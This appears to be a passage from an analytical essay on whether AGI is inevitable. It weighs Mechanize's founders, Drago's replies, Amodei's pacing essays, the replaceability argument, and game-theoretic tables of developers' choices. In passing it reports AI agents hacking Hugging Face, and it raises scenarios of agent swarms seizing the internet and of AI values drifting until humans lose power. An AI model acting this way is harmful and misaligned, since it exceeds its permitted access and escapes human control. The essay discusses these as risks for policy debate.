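A tree of dependencies supports a much weaker conclusion than the one the essay draws. The telescope and the microscope both needed lenses, but that doesn't determine which of the two came first. If five inventions all depend on one earlier invention and not on each other, people can make them in 120 different orders. In *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply to the essay, Luke Drago makes the same point about computer security, arguing that defensive technologies don't have to arrive after offensive ones.

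Drago also argues that the authors' own example of the Aztecs counts against them. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Drago expects the reply that wheeled transport reached Mexico eventually, and objects that a thesis with no time limit is unfalsifiable. The objection works well against the evidence from isolated societies. If two civilisations come to resemble each other after 10,000 years apart, that is little evidence about whether governments could hold back a technology for thirty years. The Aztecs also hadn't kept pace with the Spanish, who had guns and steel swords when the Aztecs had neither.

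Simultaneous invention is better evidence because it concerns years rather than millennia. It shows that inventions rarely depend on any particular inventor. If Hall had died in 1885, aluminium would have become cheap anyway. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. Cases like theirs show how likely a technology is when several people want it and nobody resists, which is P(A if not E) in the earlier notation. They show very little about P(A if E), the chance that it arrives despite a serious effort to prevent it. The sample is also biased, since an idea that everybody neglected or suppressed can't appear on a list of simultaneous inventions.

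The paper's one example from AI has the same weakness. The paper estimates that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This suggests that new models follow quickly once developers have the chips, but also that anyone who could restrict the chips could delay the models.

### From "competitive" to "inevitable"

The essay makes its most important inference in half a sentence: AI systems that replace workers "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". But a conclusion can't be more certain than the premises that support it. Suppose someone is 90% confident that such systems are technically possible, 90% confident that they would outcompete every combination of people and tools, and 90% confident that no coalition would hold them back. If the three premises are independent, the chance that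 all of them are true is about 73%. That is high, and would be an excellent reason to prepare for full automation, but it doesn't make full automation inevitable.

Competitive advantage also depends on the rules. The room-cleaning example shows that robots would be cheaper at scale if engineers could build them and the law let people buy them. The warning that a country without AI would fall behind assumes that its main rivals would keep it. The hard question is whether those rivals would agree to give up AI too, and then keep the agreement. The essay's only answer is its list of past failures. Even if its account of that history is correct, someone would still have to show that AI is more like printing than cloning.

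The authors might reply that laws tend to follow economics. Their *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published two weeks later, explains the decline of child labour this way. Machines made families rich enough to do without their children's wages, and compulsory schooling and bans followed. By this reasoning, a ban on automation would last only while it cost little. But *Life after work* also says that wealth "enabled society to make different choices", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that economic forces leave no choices to make. A very rich society could presumably afford to give up some extra output.

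Earlier choices can affect which technologies are competitive. Drago's example is renewable energy, which became cheap partly because governments and investors paid for it long before it could compete with coal. Drago adds that some of AI's early support came from people who weren't looking for profit, including the donors who funded OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. Drago would like investors to give the same support to AI that makes people more productive without replacing them, such as narrow scientific tools and personal assistants controlled only by their users, but admits that nobody can guarantee this would work. The argument also relied partly on how poor AI agents were at working alone in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since.

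Drago charges that the authors quietly narrow their thesis. They begin with technology in general and end with technologies that offer a decisive advantage. If people forgo a technology, the authors can always say its advantage wasn't decisive. Calling the thesis "unfalsifiable" is too strong, because one can often judge in advance how useful a technology would be. If every state had scrapped its nuclear weapons in 1950 and never built another, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. But the authors never say how quick or how large the advantage has to be, so it is hard to know what would count against them.

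### A choice about timing

The essay says early on that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. It later says that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", but that humans cannot give up a transformative technology entirely. If delay is possible, people have at least one more choice.

The delay might also be long. The authors dismiss the case of cloning because a single generation without it "tells us relatively little", but most campaigners against superintelligence would be delighted with a generation. The prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence need not be permanent, so someone could accept that full automation will arrive eventually and still sign it. The comparison with a stream has the same gap, since a dam can make a considerable difference to the people who live in the valley without abolishing the river.

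The essay closes with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago thinks this shows that the writers don't truly believe their own claim of inevitability, because anyone who believed a cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. Karl Marx likewise called the workers' revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and John Calvin preached to people whose salvation he believed God had already decided.

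This goes too far and repeats the mistake of the idle argument. A patient who is certain to recover may still take medicine to recover sooner. Similarly, the authors can consistently believe that full automation will come whatever they do and that it will come sooner with their help. But by inviting others to help, they concede that people can change the date. If engineers can bring it forward by joining Mechanize, they can delay it by working on something else, and legislators may be able to delay it much longer.

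Individual engineers may matter more in AI than in most fields. Drago points out that Meta offered a billion dollars to a single researcher, who declined. In August 2026, Google was in talks with Mechanize, a company of about 35 people, to hire some of its staff and license its technology. Dina reports that the deal would be worth more than $1.5 billion. When a few people are worth that much to a company, their decisions probably affect how fast it develops AI. This is evidence that talented people could slow AI down, but not that they could stop it.

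"Technocalvinism" is Drago's name for the belief that technology is preordained, which leaves the people who build it blameless. Part of the essay is open to this charge, since "somebody else would do it" is a familiar excuse. But the essay as a whole isn't much of an excuse, because the authors think they deserve some credit for automating the economy.

### Why they want it sooner

Barnett and colleagues argue separately that full automation is inevitable and that it would be good. They acknowledge that a reader who accepts the first claim might still want to delay automation, and they argue against delay on its merits. They expect the benefits to far outweigh the costs. The benefits they list are material abundance, cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people now living, the end of chronic pain, and an unprecedented burst of invention. A fair criticism is that this part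 of the essay is very short and they barely discuss the costs.

*Life after work* accepts that full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to stay alive. But wages are only one kind of income, and the authors expect people to live on investments, rent and government payments. Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens, who are a small minority, receive generous benefits. After full automation, everyone would be in the position of a Qatari citizen, with machines doing the migrants' work. They calculate that if the American economy and its tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

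All this depends on somebody sharing the money. The authors expect this to happen because developed countries have raised their social spending over the past century, from less than 10% of national income to between 15% and 35%. They concede that people with no capital might "perhaps even starve", but consider the risk quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", a group that excludes most of the world's people.

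Drago replies that people who no longer produce anything would have no leverage over those who own the machines. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens, and Qatar is one of the better cases. Drago's argument seems stronger. Social spending grew in countries whose governments depended on their citizens' work and taxes, so the trend is weak evidence of how governments that need neither would behave.

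Drago also quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed there was a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Drago asks why someone who believes this would start a company to speed up automation. Barnett can answer that low wages needn't matter to people with other income. It is harder for him to answer his own warning, in the same article, that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AGI "may well be negative for human welfare". *Life after work* doesn't mention that possibility.

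Neither essay discusses the danger that people might lose control of AI, which is MIRI's main reason for wanting a halt. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that full automation would save all of them from the day it arrived, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. There are about eight billion people alive, so roughly speaking, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. That threshold would be lower if medical progress were slower, or if we gave any weight to future generations. Whether someone should want AI sooner therefore depends on how much they think delay would reduce the risk, which they can judge without deciding whether AGI is inevitable.

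### Barnett's earlier comment

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit took the essay as an example of clever people finding reasons to think themselves heroes while doing harm. As evidence, Kulveit cited an online comment that Barnett had written about two years earlier. In it Barnett described AI systems gradually taking over almost all work, people retiring and handing over the real power, and the systems' values drifting until they stopped following human wishes, which led to human disempowerment or extinction. Barnett called this outcome somewhat likely and very bad, and didn't know what to do about it, but put its probability at no more than 50%, mainly because people might use AI to foresee the problem and find ways to prevent it. Kulveit complained that the essay now presented much the same prediction as inevitable and good, when Barnett had earlier treated it as a disaster that might be avoided.

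Barnett answered that the change was smaller than it looked and that the old comment was badly worded, because it failed to distinguish two ways people might lose power. Barnett said it would be bad if AI systems seized power by force, but probably good or at least neutral if people gave it up willingly through law and trade, and pointed to another comment from 2023 that had already said so. Barnett still thinks the old scenario is the most likely way for AI to go wrong, but considers a violent takeover unlikely, doubts that a pause would make it less likely, and would accept the risk because faster progress could save lives.

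The second comment shows that some of Barnett's optimism came before Mechanize, so the company can't fully explain it. But the distinction between force and consent doesn't fit the first comment well. In that story, people hand over power peacefully, and doing so later leads to disaster. A willing transfer of power may therefore be the first stage of the outcome Barnett still calls bad.

Kulveit's comparison proves less about inevitability than it seems to. Barnett had thought the ending of the story was avoidable, not the automation that led up to it. One can consistently believe that nobody will prevent full automation and that people can still influence what comes afterwards. But the essay's claim that technologies will arrive in roughly the same way "regardless of what choices we make now" does conflict with the earlier comment. If that were true, there would be little point in using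 AI to look for a better ending.

### Inevitable, but not necessarily soon

People can think AGI is unstoppable without thinking it is close. When Barnett and Erdil were colleagues at Epoch AI, they recorded a discussion of why Erdil's timelines for important milestones were two or three times longer than Barnett's. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation, as of November 2026, as 2040. (Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, is an investor in Mechanize.) Even this is much sooner than Erdil used to expect. In a 2025 interview, Patel asked why it should take another 30 years to automate remote work alone.

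Erdil now works at Google DeepMind. The other guest in the 2026 discussion was Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed mainly over whether recursive self-improvement will soon take off even without extra chips. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but he still thinks people can change the outcome. He thinks they will probably lose control of AI "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". Erdil, who co-wrote the essay on inevitability, expects to wait another fourteen years.

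The long wait doesn't help the case for inevitability. Several American presidential elections will take place before 2040, and there may be accidents or treaties that nobody foresees. Chips will also get cheaper, which would make a ban harder to enforce, so the delay could favour either side. But the further away the date, the harder it is to be sure that no coalition will form before then. Patel also labels one part of the conversation "Why Ege thinks it's too early to pause". This is a reasonable objection to pausing now, but it leaves open the possibility that a later pause might be right.

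### Accelerationists and techno-optimists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its founding posts both claim that AGI cannot be stopped and endorse building it, and they run the two together much more than Mechanize does. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, that intelligence and free markets are part of this tendency, and that people should therefore embrace it instead of fighting it. Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't show that the tendency is good, because destructive processes such as forest fires also release energy very effectively. The endorsement has to rest on the value that the movement's supporters place on growth and the spread of intelligence for their own sake.

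The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", from October 2023, is almost entirely an endorsement of technology and gives no date for AGI. Andreessen believes AI can save lives, and concludes that slowing it down leads to deaths and amounts to a kind of murder. This makes sense only if people can slow AI down. Andreessen evidently thinks they can, since the manifesto also lists ideas he regards as enemies of progress, including the precautionary principle.

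## Developers who say that someone else would build it anyway

Some people who run AI companies think AGI could be catastrophic but are trying to build it anyway. They usually say that someone will build it whatever they do, so it should be someone careful. Mechanize's founders also think that others would build it, but they are mostly looking forward to the result.

Sam Altman put the idea briefly in 2019 when he said, "Technology happens because it is possible." Garrison Lovely notes in Obsolete that Altman was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The bomb is an awkward precedent for this argument, because many of its designers joined out of fear that Germany would build one first, and Germany never came close. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up. Nearly all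 of his colleagues stayed, and kept working after Germany surrendered. Their fear of a German bomb was a good reason to start, but few of them checked whether it was still justified.

### What Dario Amodei has said about stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained this position at greater length than anyone else in the industry. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is about "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do at a computer. This is more than AGI requires. Amodei wrote that stopping this technology, "or even substantially slowing" it, is "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe is so simple that somebody was probably bound to find it once people had invented the transistor. If one company refuses to build powerful AI, he wrote, "others will do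 so nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he couldn't see how anyone would convince them to stop.

In his next paragraph, Amodei writes that democracies could hold autocracies back for a few years by refusing to sell them chips and chipmaking equipment, and could spend that lead building more carefully. So he did think that somebody could slow the technology substantially, at least in China. His argument supports a narrower claim than "untenable" suggests, namely that democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead.

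By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He was convinced because AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer and OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he kept his limit from January. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

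In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the question of stopping altogether in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. These are reasons for not wanting to stop, but they don't show that a worldwide halt is infeasible, and the point about authoritarian states counts only against a halt that they don't join. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing in safe AI, "we would stop".

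### The argument in four premises

The replaceability argument holds that one may build a thing because others would build it anyway, perhaps less carefully. Applied to AGI, it runs:

1. If our company does not build AGI, another will, and nearly as soon. (A forecast about rivals.)
2. No agreement or law that we could help to bring about would stop them. (An unstoppability claim.)
3. AGI is less likely to end in disaster if we are among the builders. (A prediction about the company's own influence.)
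4. It is right to take part in something dangerous if the danger is smaller with us than without us. (A value judgement.)

Therefore, it is right for us to build AGI.

People often state only the first premise, that someone else would build AGI anyway. The second, that no one could stop them, is the easiest to overlook. If rivals would build AGI when left alone but a treaty could stop them, the company could work for the treaty instead of building AGI or standing aside. The argument succeeds only if working for the treaty is hopeless, or at least worth less than what the company can achieve by building.

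Anthropic relies most heavily on the third premise. Amodei says the company aims to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices, rather than to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few of these messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for one company to make others safer, though the only evidence here is his own account.

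A general difficulty with the third premise is that every new company thinks it will be the careful one. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company in 2021, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible one ever since. Both may have been right about their rivals. But each new company also makes the first premise truer for all the others, so the argument has helped create the race it describes.

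Philosophers have argued about the fourth premise for decades. Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who objects to chemical weapons and hears of a job developing them. If George turns it down, a keener chemist will take it and work faster. Someone who judges actions only by their results will tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice left out how much it matters to George what he himself spends his life doing. An engineer may agree with Amodei about all the facts and still refuse to work at any AI company for the same kind of reason.

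Anthropic defends building AI for its benefits, as well as on the grounds that someone else would build it anyway. In September Amodei wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The loss of benefits would be a reason to build even if no rival existed. Critics who treat everything Anthropic publishes as an excuse about rivals miss this straightforward endorsement of building AI.

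### When joining helps and when it harms

A new company can affect the chance of disaster in three ways. Its care may make AGI safer. Its competition may bring AGI forward, leaving everybody less time for safety research. It may also make an agreement to stop less likely, because there is one more company to persuade and more money at stake. If *s* is the chance of an agreement that stops AGI and *d* is the chance of disaster if somebody builds it, the overall chance of disaster is

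(1 − *s*) × *d*.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Company stays out | Company joins a crowded field | Company joins and takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an agreement to stop | 30% | 28% | 15% |
| Chance of disaster if AGI is built, before the company has any effect | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Change due to the company's care | – | −5 points | −5 points |
| Change due to lost time | – | +1 point | +3 points |
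| Chance of disaster if AGI is built | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| Overall chance of disaster | 14% | 11.5% | 15.3% |

In the crowded field, the company hardly changes the timing or the politics, and joining clearly helps. When the company takes the lead, joining does harm. The company could still truthfully say that it had made AGI safer, because the risk is 18% instead of 20%. But it has also made AGI more likely, which outweighs the gain in safety.

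Joining reduces the overall risk only if *d* shrinks by a larger factor than (1 − *s*) grows. Suppose that joining lowers *s* by ten percentage points. If the chance of an agreement falls from 10% to zero, the company has to reduce *d* by only a tenth to compensate. If it falls from 90% to 80%, the company has to halve *d*. Joining is therefore much harder to justify for people who think an agreement is close than for people who think one is hopeless, even if they agree about how careful the company is.

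Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks running both races is a bad trade-off, since Amodei also says that a company can pull others upward from second place.

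Anthropic's best answer is that joining can make an agreement more likely. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz reports. They would probably not have responded like that to somebody who had stayed out of the industry. If this influence is large enough, *s* goes up when the company joins, and the harm in the last column disappears. It is much harder to say whether Anthropic has raised *s* overall, because its success has also given investors a great deal to lose. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion when it went public in November, the largest initial public offering on record.

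The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AGI. Someone who expects AGI to cure most major diseases will see a successful agreement to stop as a serious loss, and will be more willing to join in building it than the table suggests.

### From "we alone cannot stop it" to "it cannot be stopped"

AI companies are like the voters who can't individually swing an election. It's possible that AGI would still be built if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google stopped alone, but not if all three did. Each company can truthfully repeat the first premise of the replaceability argument, but that premise doesn't cover what would happen if they stopped together.

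In June 2026, Anthropic's researchers reasoned correctly from the same starting point. The Dallas Express reports their warning that a laboratory or nation trying to slow development alone would probably fail, because its competitors would race ahead. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, and did not conclude that slowing down was impossible. EM360Tech explains that they thought a pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to agree on when it begins, when it ends and who checks compliance.

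More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar argument in July, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. They wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This amounts to saying that nobody can slow AI down yet, which doesn't mean that nobody ever could.

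Amodei's January essay also avoids the simple version of the mistake. He considers one company, then all the companies in democracies, and then the autocracies, and gives a reason at each stage. In the last and weakest stage, he argues that AI is so valuable, and enforcement so difficult, that he can't see how anyone would persuade authoritarian states to stop. He may be right, but this is an argument about high-level incentives, and elsewhere in the essay he criticises people who think catastrophe is certain for treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. By that standard, his own argument justifies serious doubt about an agreement but doesn't show that one is impossible. Whether states could enforce a halt depends on details that he doesn't discuss.

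Others question how bad it would be to lose the race. Bauschard agrees in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei hasn't shown that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. A small advantage in AI models might not lead to military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If Bauschard is right, democracies could safely slow down more than Amodei allows.

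### A game in which everyone would rather halt

Developers can all prefer a halt and still all build. Suppose that each developer values the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers being better (the numbers are again invented):

| | All rivals halt | At least one rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You halt | 10 | 0 |
| You build | 6 | 3 |

As in Grace's game with a 50% risk of disaster, you would prefer to halt if all your rivals halt, and to build if any of them builds. Let *q* be the chance that all of them halt. Halting is worth 10*q* on average and building is worth 6*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so halting is the better choice only if *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

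Suppose there are six developers, and each thinks that every rival is 80% likely to halt, independently of the others. The chance that all five rivals halt is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This is below 43%, so all six build, even though each wanted to halt and thought that any given rival probably would. Afterwards, each can cite the five rivals who built AGI as evidence that it was right not to trust them.

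An agreement would help here, though changing anyone's values wouldn't. If a single agreement with inspectors had an 80% chance of binding all five rivals, halting would be worth 8 and building only 5.4. This is the best argument for Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. He calls it the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic has adopted it without waiting for others, and Huamani reports that OpenAI has made the same commitment.

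*Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed that developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AGI companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Amodei admits that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and four companies are already defending the antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

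Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would build even if it were sure that everyone else had halted. Changing the 6 in the table to 12 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance about rivals is then useless, because a developer who trusts the others has even more reason to cheat, and only penalties will work. A laboratory that slows down alone risks defeat in both games, so that risk doesn't show which one the companies are playing. Their public statements don't show it either, because a company that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to halt and would also say that it was willing to halt.

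The first table doesn't fit Amodei's view of a complete stop, which he calls undesirable, but it may fit his view of a slowdown. One determined rival is enough to put everybody in the right-hand column, and Berkowitz observes that nobody in China is changing their mind in the same way. This is a serious obstacle to a complete halt, but it matters less for a slowdown, because a developer who is ahead can slow down a little without being overtaken. In his November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. On those figures, the US companies could together delay for some months without being overtaken by China, and the company in front could delay for a few weeks without being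 overtaken by anyone.

### Acting on what rivals will actually do

The best defence of these companies is that they have to act on what their rivals will actually do, rather than what those rivals ought to do. If five others are going to build AGI, a careful sixth company that stays out only loses its own influence. I think this is right when joining has little effect on the timing or the politics, as in the crowded field above. It is less convincing for a company at the front, because its rivals' plans depend partly on its own. For example, Anthropic can't treat OpenAI's speed as fixed when OpenAI is speeding up to keep pace with Anthropic.

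If a company builds AGI only because others would, it should want to be released from the race, and it should support laws that bind everyone, including laws that would cost it money. It should accept inspection before its rivals do, and use its lead to be careful rather than to get further ahead. It should also avoid telling governments that a halt is impossible, because saying so makes a halt less likely.

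Anthropic's record is mixed but better than its critics often admit. It delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants the government to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, though Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. One would expect this gap from a company that prefers a joint slowdown and can't sustain a long one alone, though it may look hypocritical. The former Trump official David Sacks gave too little weight to the difference between a joint slowdown and a solo one in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise their proposals were a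 bid for "regulatory capture". Still, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and Anthropic's delay shows that at least one of them can in practice. Some critics, including Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubt that a company winning the race should be trusted to set its pace.

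Other leaders have said when they would slow down. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development so that society can adapt, and Axios reports that OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face incident. Hassabis proposed in July that companies show new models to a US standards body 30 days before launch. Semafor reports that he wants the leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown if the body finds major risks.

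Amodei's "we would stop" is a different kind of promise. It depends on whether Anthropic believes that safe AI is possible, and doesn't mention rivals. That is consistent with the replaceability argument, since a company that couldn't make AGI any safer would have no reason to join the race. But OpenAI and the Chinese government can't learn from it what they could do to make Anthropic stop. OpenAI came closer in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project was about to build AGI first. But that was still a promise to let somebody else build AGI. A company that builds AGI only because its rivals do could promise to halt if they halted too, and name the companies and countries that would have to join, the kinds of training that would have to end, and the inspectors it would trust.

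## Critics who say that AGI's inevitability is a story

Some critics of the AI industry focus more on who gains when people believe AGI is coming than on whether it is. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that executives, investors and governments make AGI seem inevitable through choices they could make differently. Other critics also reject the forecast itself and expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did.

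### Decisions that look like destiny

According to O'Sullivan, investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be happening there, and governments delay regulation because they don't want to handicap their national champions. All this makes AGI seem even nearer. O'Sullivan argues that when executives say nobody can stop progress, they hide the decisions behind it, and takes them to mean "you can't stop us". People who accept the executives' claim about AGI "stop asking whether it should be built".

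Technical vocabulary can have the same effect. Researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making AI do what people want, and O'Sullivan thinks the word assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. Predicted dates can also have this effect. Since the mid-twentieth century, experts have kept promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to have to answer for the prediction yet.

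The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its best example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to coordinate a solution to climate change. On this reasoning, we should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. Taxpayers can lose a lot of money on promises like this. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI and failed to meet even its own goals.

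In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe how people begin with AGI as a speculative possibility that has some probability, then treat it as a given that limits every other policy choice. They argue that AGI should instead be treated as one outcome that governments could promote or avoid. They call treating it as given technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely regardless of what people choose. Swartz's modal fallacy helps to explain this move from the forecast to the unstoppability claim.

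In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) finds something similar in two 2024 essays, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Scholars of technology use "sociotechnical imaginary" for a widely shared picture of a desirable future that science will bring about. Barkett argues that each chief executive presents such a picture, with AGI as the next stage of human history and companies like his own as the natural guides to it. Barkett writes that futures in which AGI arrives more slowly or somebody else governs it "simply do not appear" in either essay, even to be argued against.

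This is a strong case against the idle argument, especially when the governments making that argument are helping to bring AGI about. But a belief can be true even if it benefits the people who promote it. And although different choices would produce a different future, as O'Sullivan says, it doesn't follow that enough people could be persuaded to make them together.

People stop asking whether AGI should be built when they believe that nobody can do anything about it. The forecast that AGI will be built doesn't seem to stop them by itself. Many of the people who asked loudest in 2026, including Sanders, Casar and over a thousand employees of AI companies, did so because they took the forecast seriously. Critics therefore have a particular reason to separate the forecast from the belief that people are powerless, and they don't always manage to.

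### What the company leaders wrote

O'Sullivan reports that executives declare that AGI is coming "whether we like it or not", but names none of them. The charge is fair against at least two. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that in 2021 Altman described the coming future as "unstoppable", and in January 2026 Amodei called stopping AI "fundamentally untenable".

Some critics pick weaker examples. Müller and Spielkamp accuse Altman of treating AGI as inevitable because he wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". But knowing how to build something doesn't mean it will be built. Engineers know how to build many bridges that will never be built. Müller and Spielkamp also quote the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that for business to go on as usual, current trends in AI "must effectively grind to a halt". This is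 a conditional forecast, and a campaigner for a ban could agree with it and try to halt those trends.

Altman wrote that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will", and Barkett objects that a path implies a destination which exists before anyone chooses to go there. But Altman includes human will in what the path is made of, which suggests he thinks people's choices matter. Barkett is more convincing about Altman's three-word history of the field, "deep learning worked". It leaves out the rival research programmes, the investors who chose between them and the enormous sums they spent, and makes AI sound like something people found rather than built.

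The passage from Amodei describes a tendency towards democracy, not towards AGI. He argues that basic moral intuitions lead towards the rule of law and democracy, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get humanity there sooner. Barkett reasonably complains that this makes opposition to AGI look like a moral error, but that shows Amodei endorsing AGI, not calling it inevitable. The complaint about missing alternatives also fits Amodei's 2024 essay much better than his recent writing. In 2026 he argued at length about whether anyone could or should stop AI, and his critics can now respond to those arguments.

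The AI Now Institute exaggerates companies' forecasts when it says that they "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away". Its own references include a boast of "as little as two years" and a March 2025 prediction from Hassabis of five to ten years.

The strangest example is in a footnote, where Müller and Spielkamp write that determinism often takes a more pessimistic tone. They cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time as an example, but that article calls for shutting down the development of advanced AI everywhere. Someone who believed that technology develops regardless of what people choose would have no reason to call for a shutdown.

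### Can a call for a ban be fatalistic?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, make the same charge in much more detail. They chose one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem* for people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for scholars who study the harms that AI does now. They asked four questions about each text, including whether it depicts AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for people to shape it, for example through leadership or regulation.

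MIRI wants a worldwide ban, so it seems to think that people have a great deal of room to change the outcome. Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic", and in the same sentence report its warning of catastrophe "unless urgent, drastic intervention is undertaken". The second half of the sentence contradicts the first, because a fatalist thinks that the catastrophe will happen whether or not anyone intervenes.

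The original text doesn't support the critics' reading. MIRI calls extinction the "default outcome" if governments do not step in, and people can change a default. In MIRI's briefing, the off switch is meant to "preserve the option of shutting down" development when there is enough political will, and a fatalist would see no reason to preserve that option. The best evidence for the charge of fatalism is still MIRI's unconditional remark about how little time the world has.

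Two of their more specific readings are also wrong. They write that MIRI presents a global off switch as the "sole viable intervention", but MIRI calls the switch the top immediate priority and describes not building superintelligence as "the main way we see" to avoid catastrophe. They also write that DAIR is "the only perspective that centers on refusal", meaning the idea that not building something can be a principled and necessary choice. But MIRI also centers on refusal, since its main proposal is "to not build ASI [artificial superintelligence] at all", at least until scientists agree that it can be done without destroying humanity.

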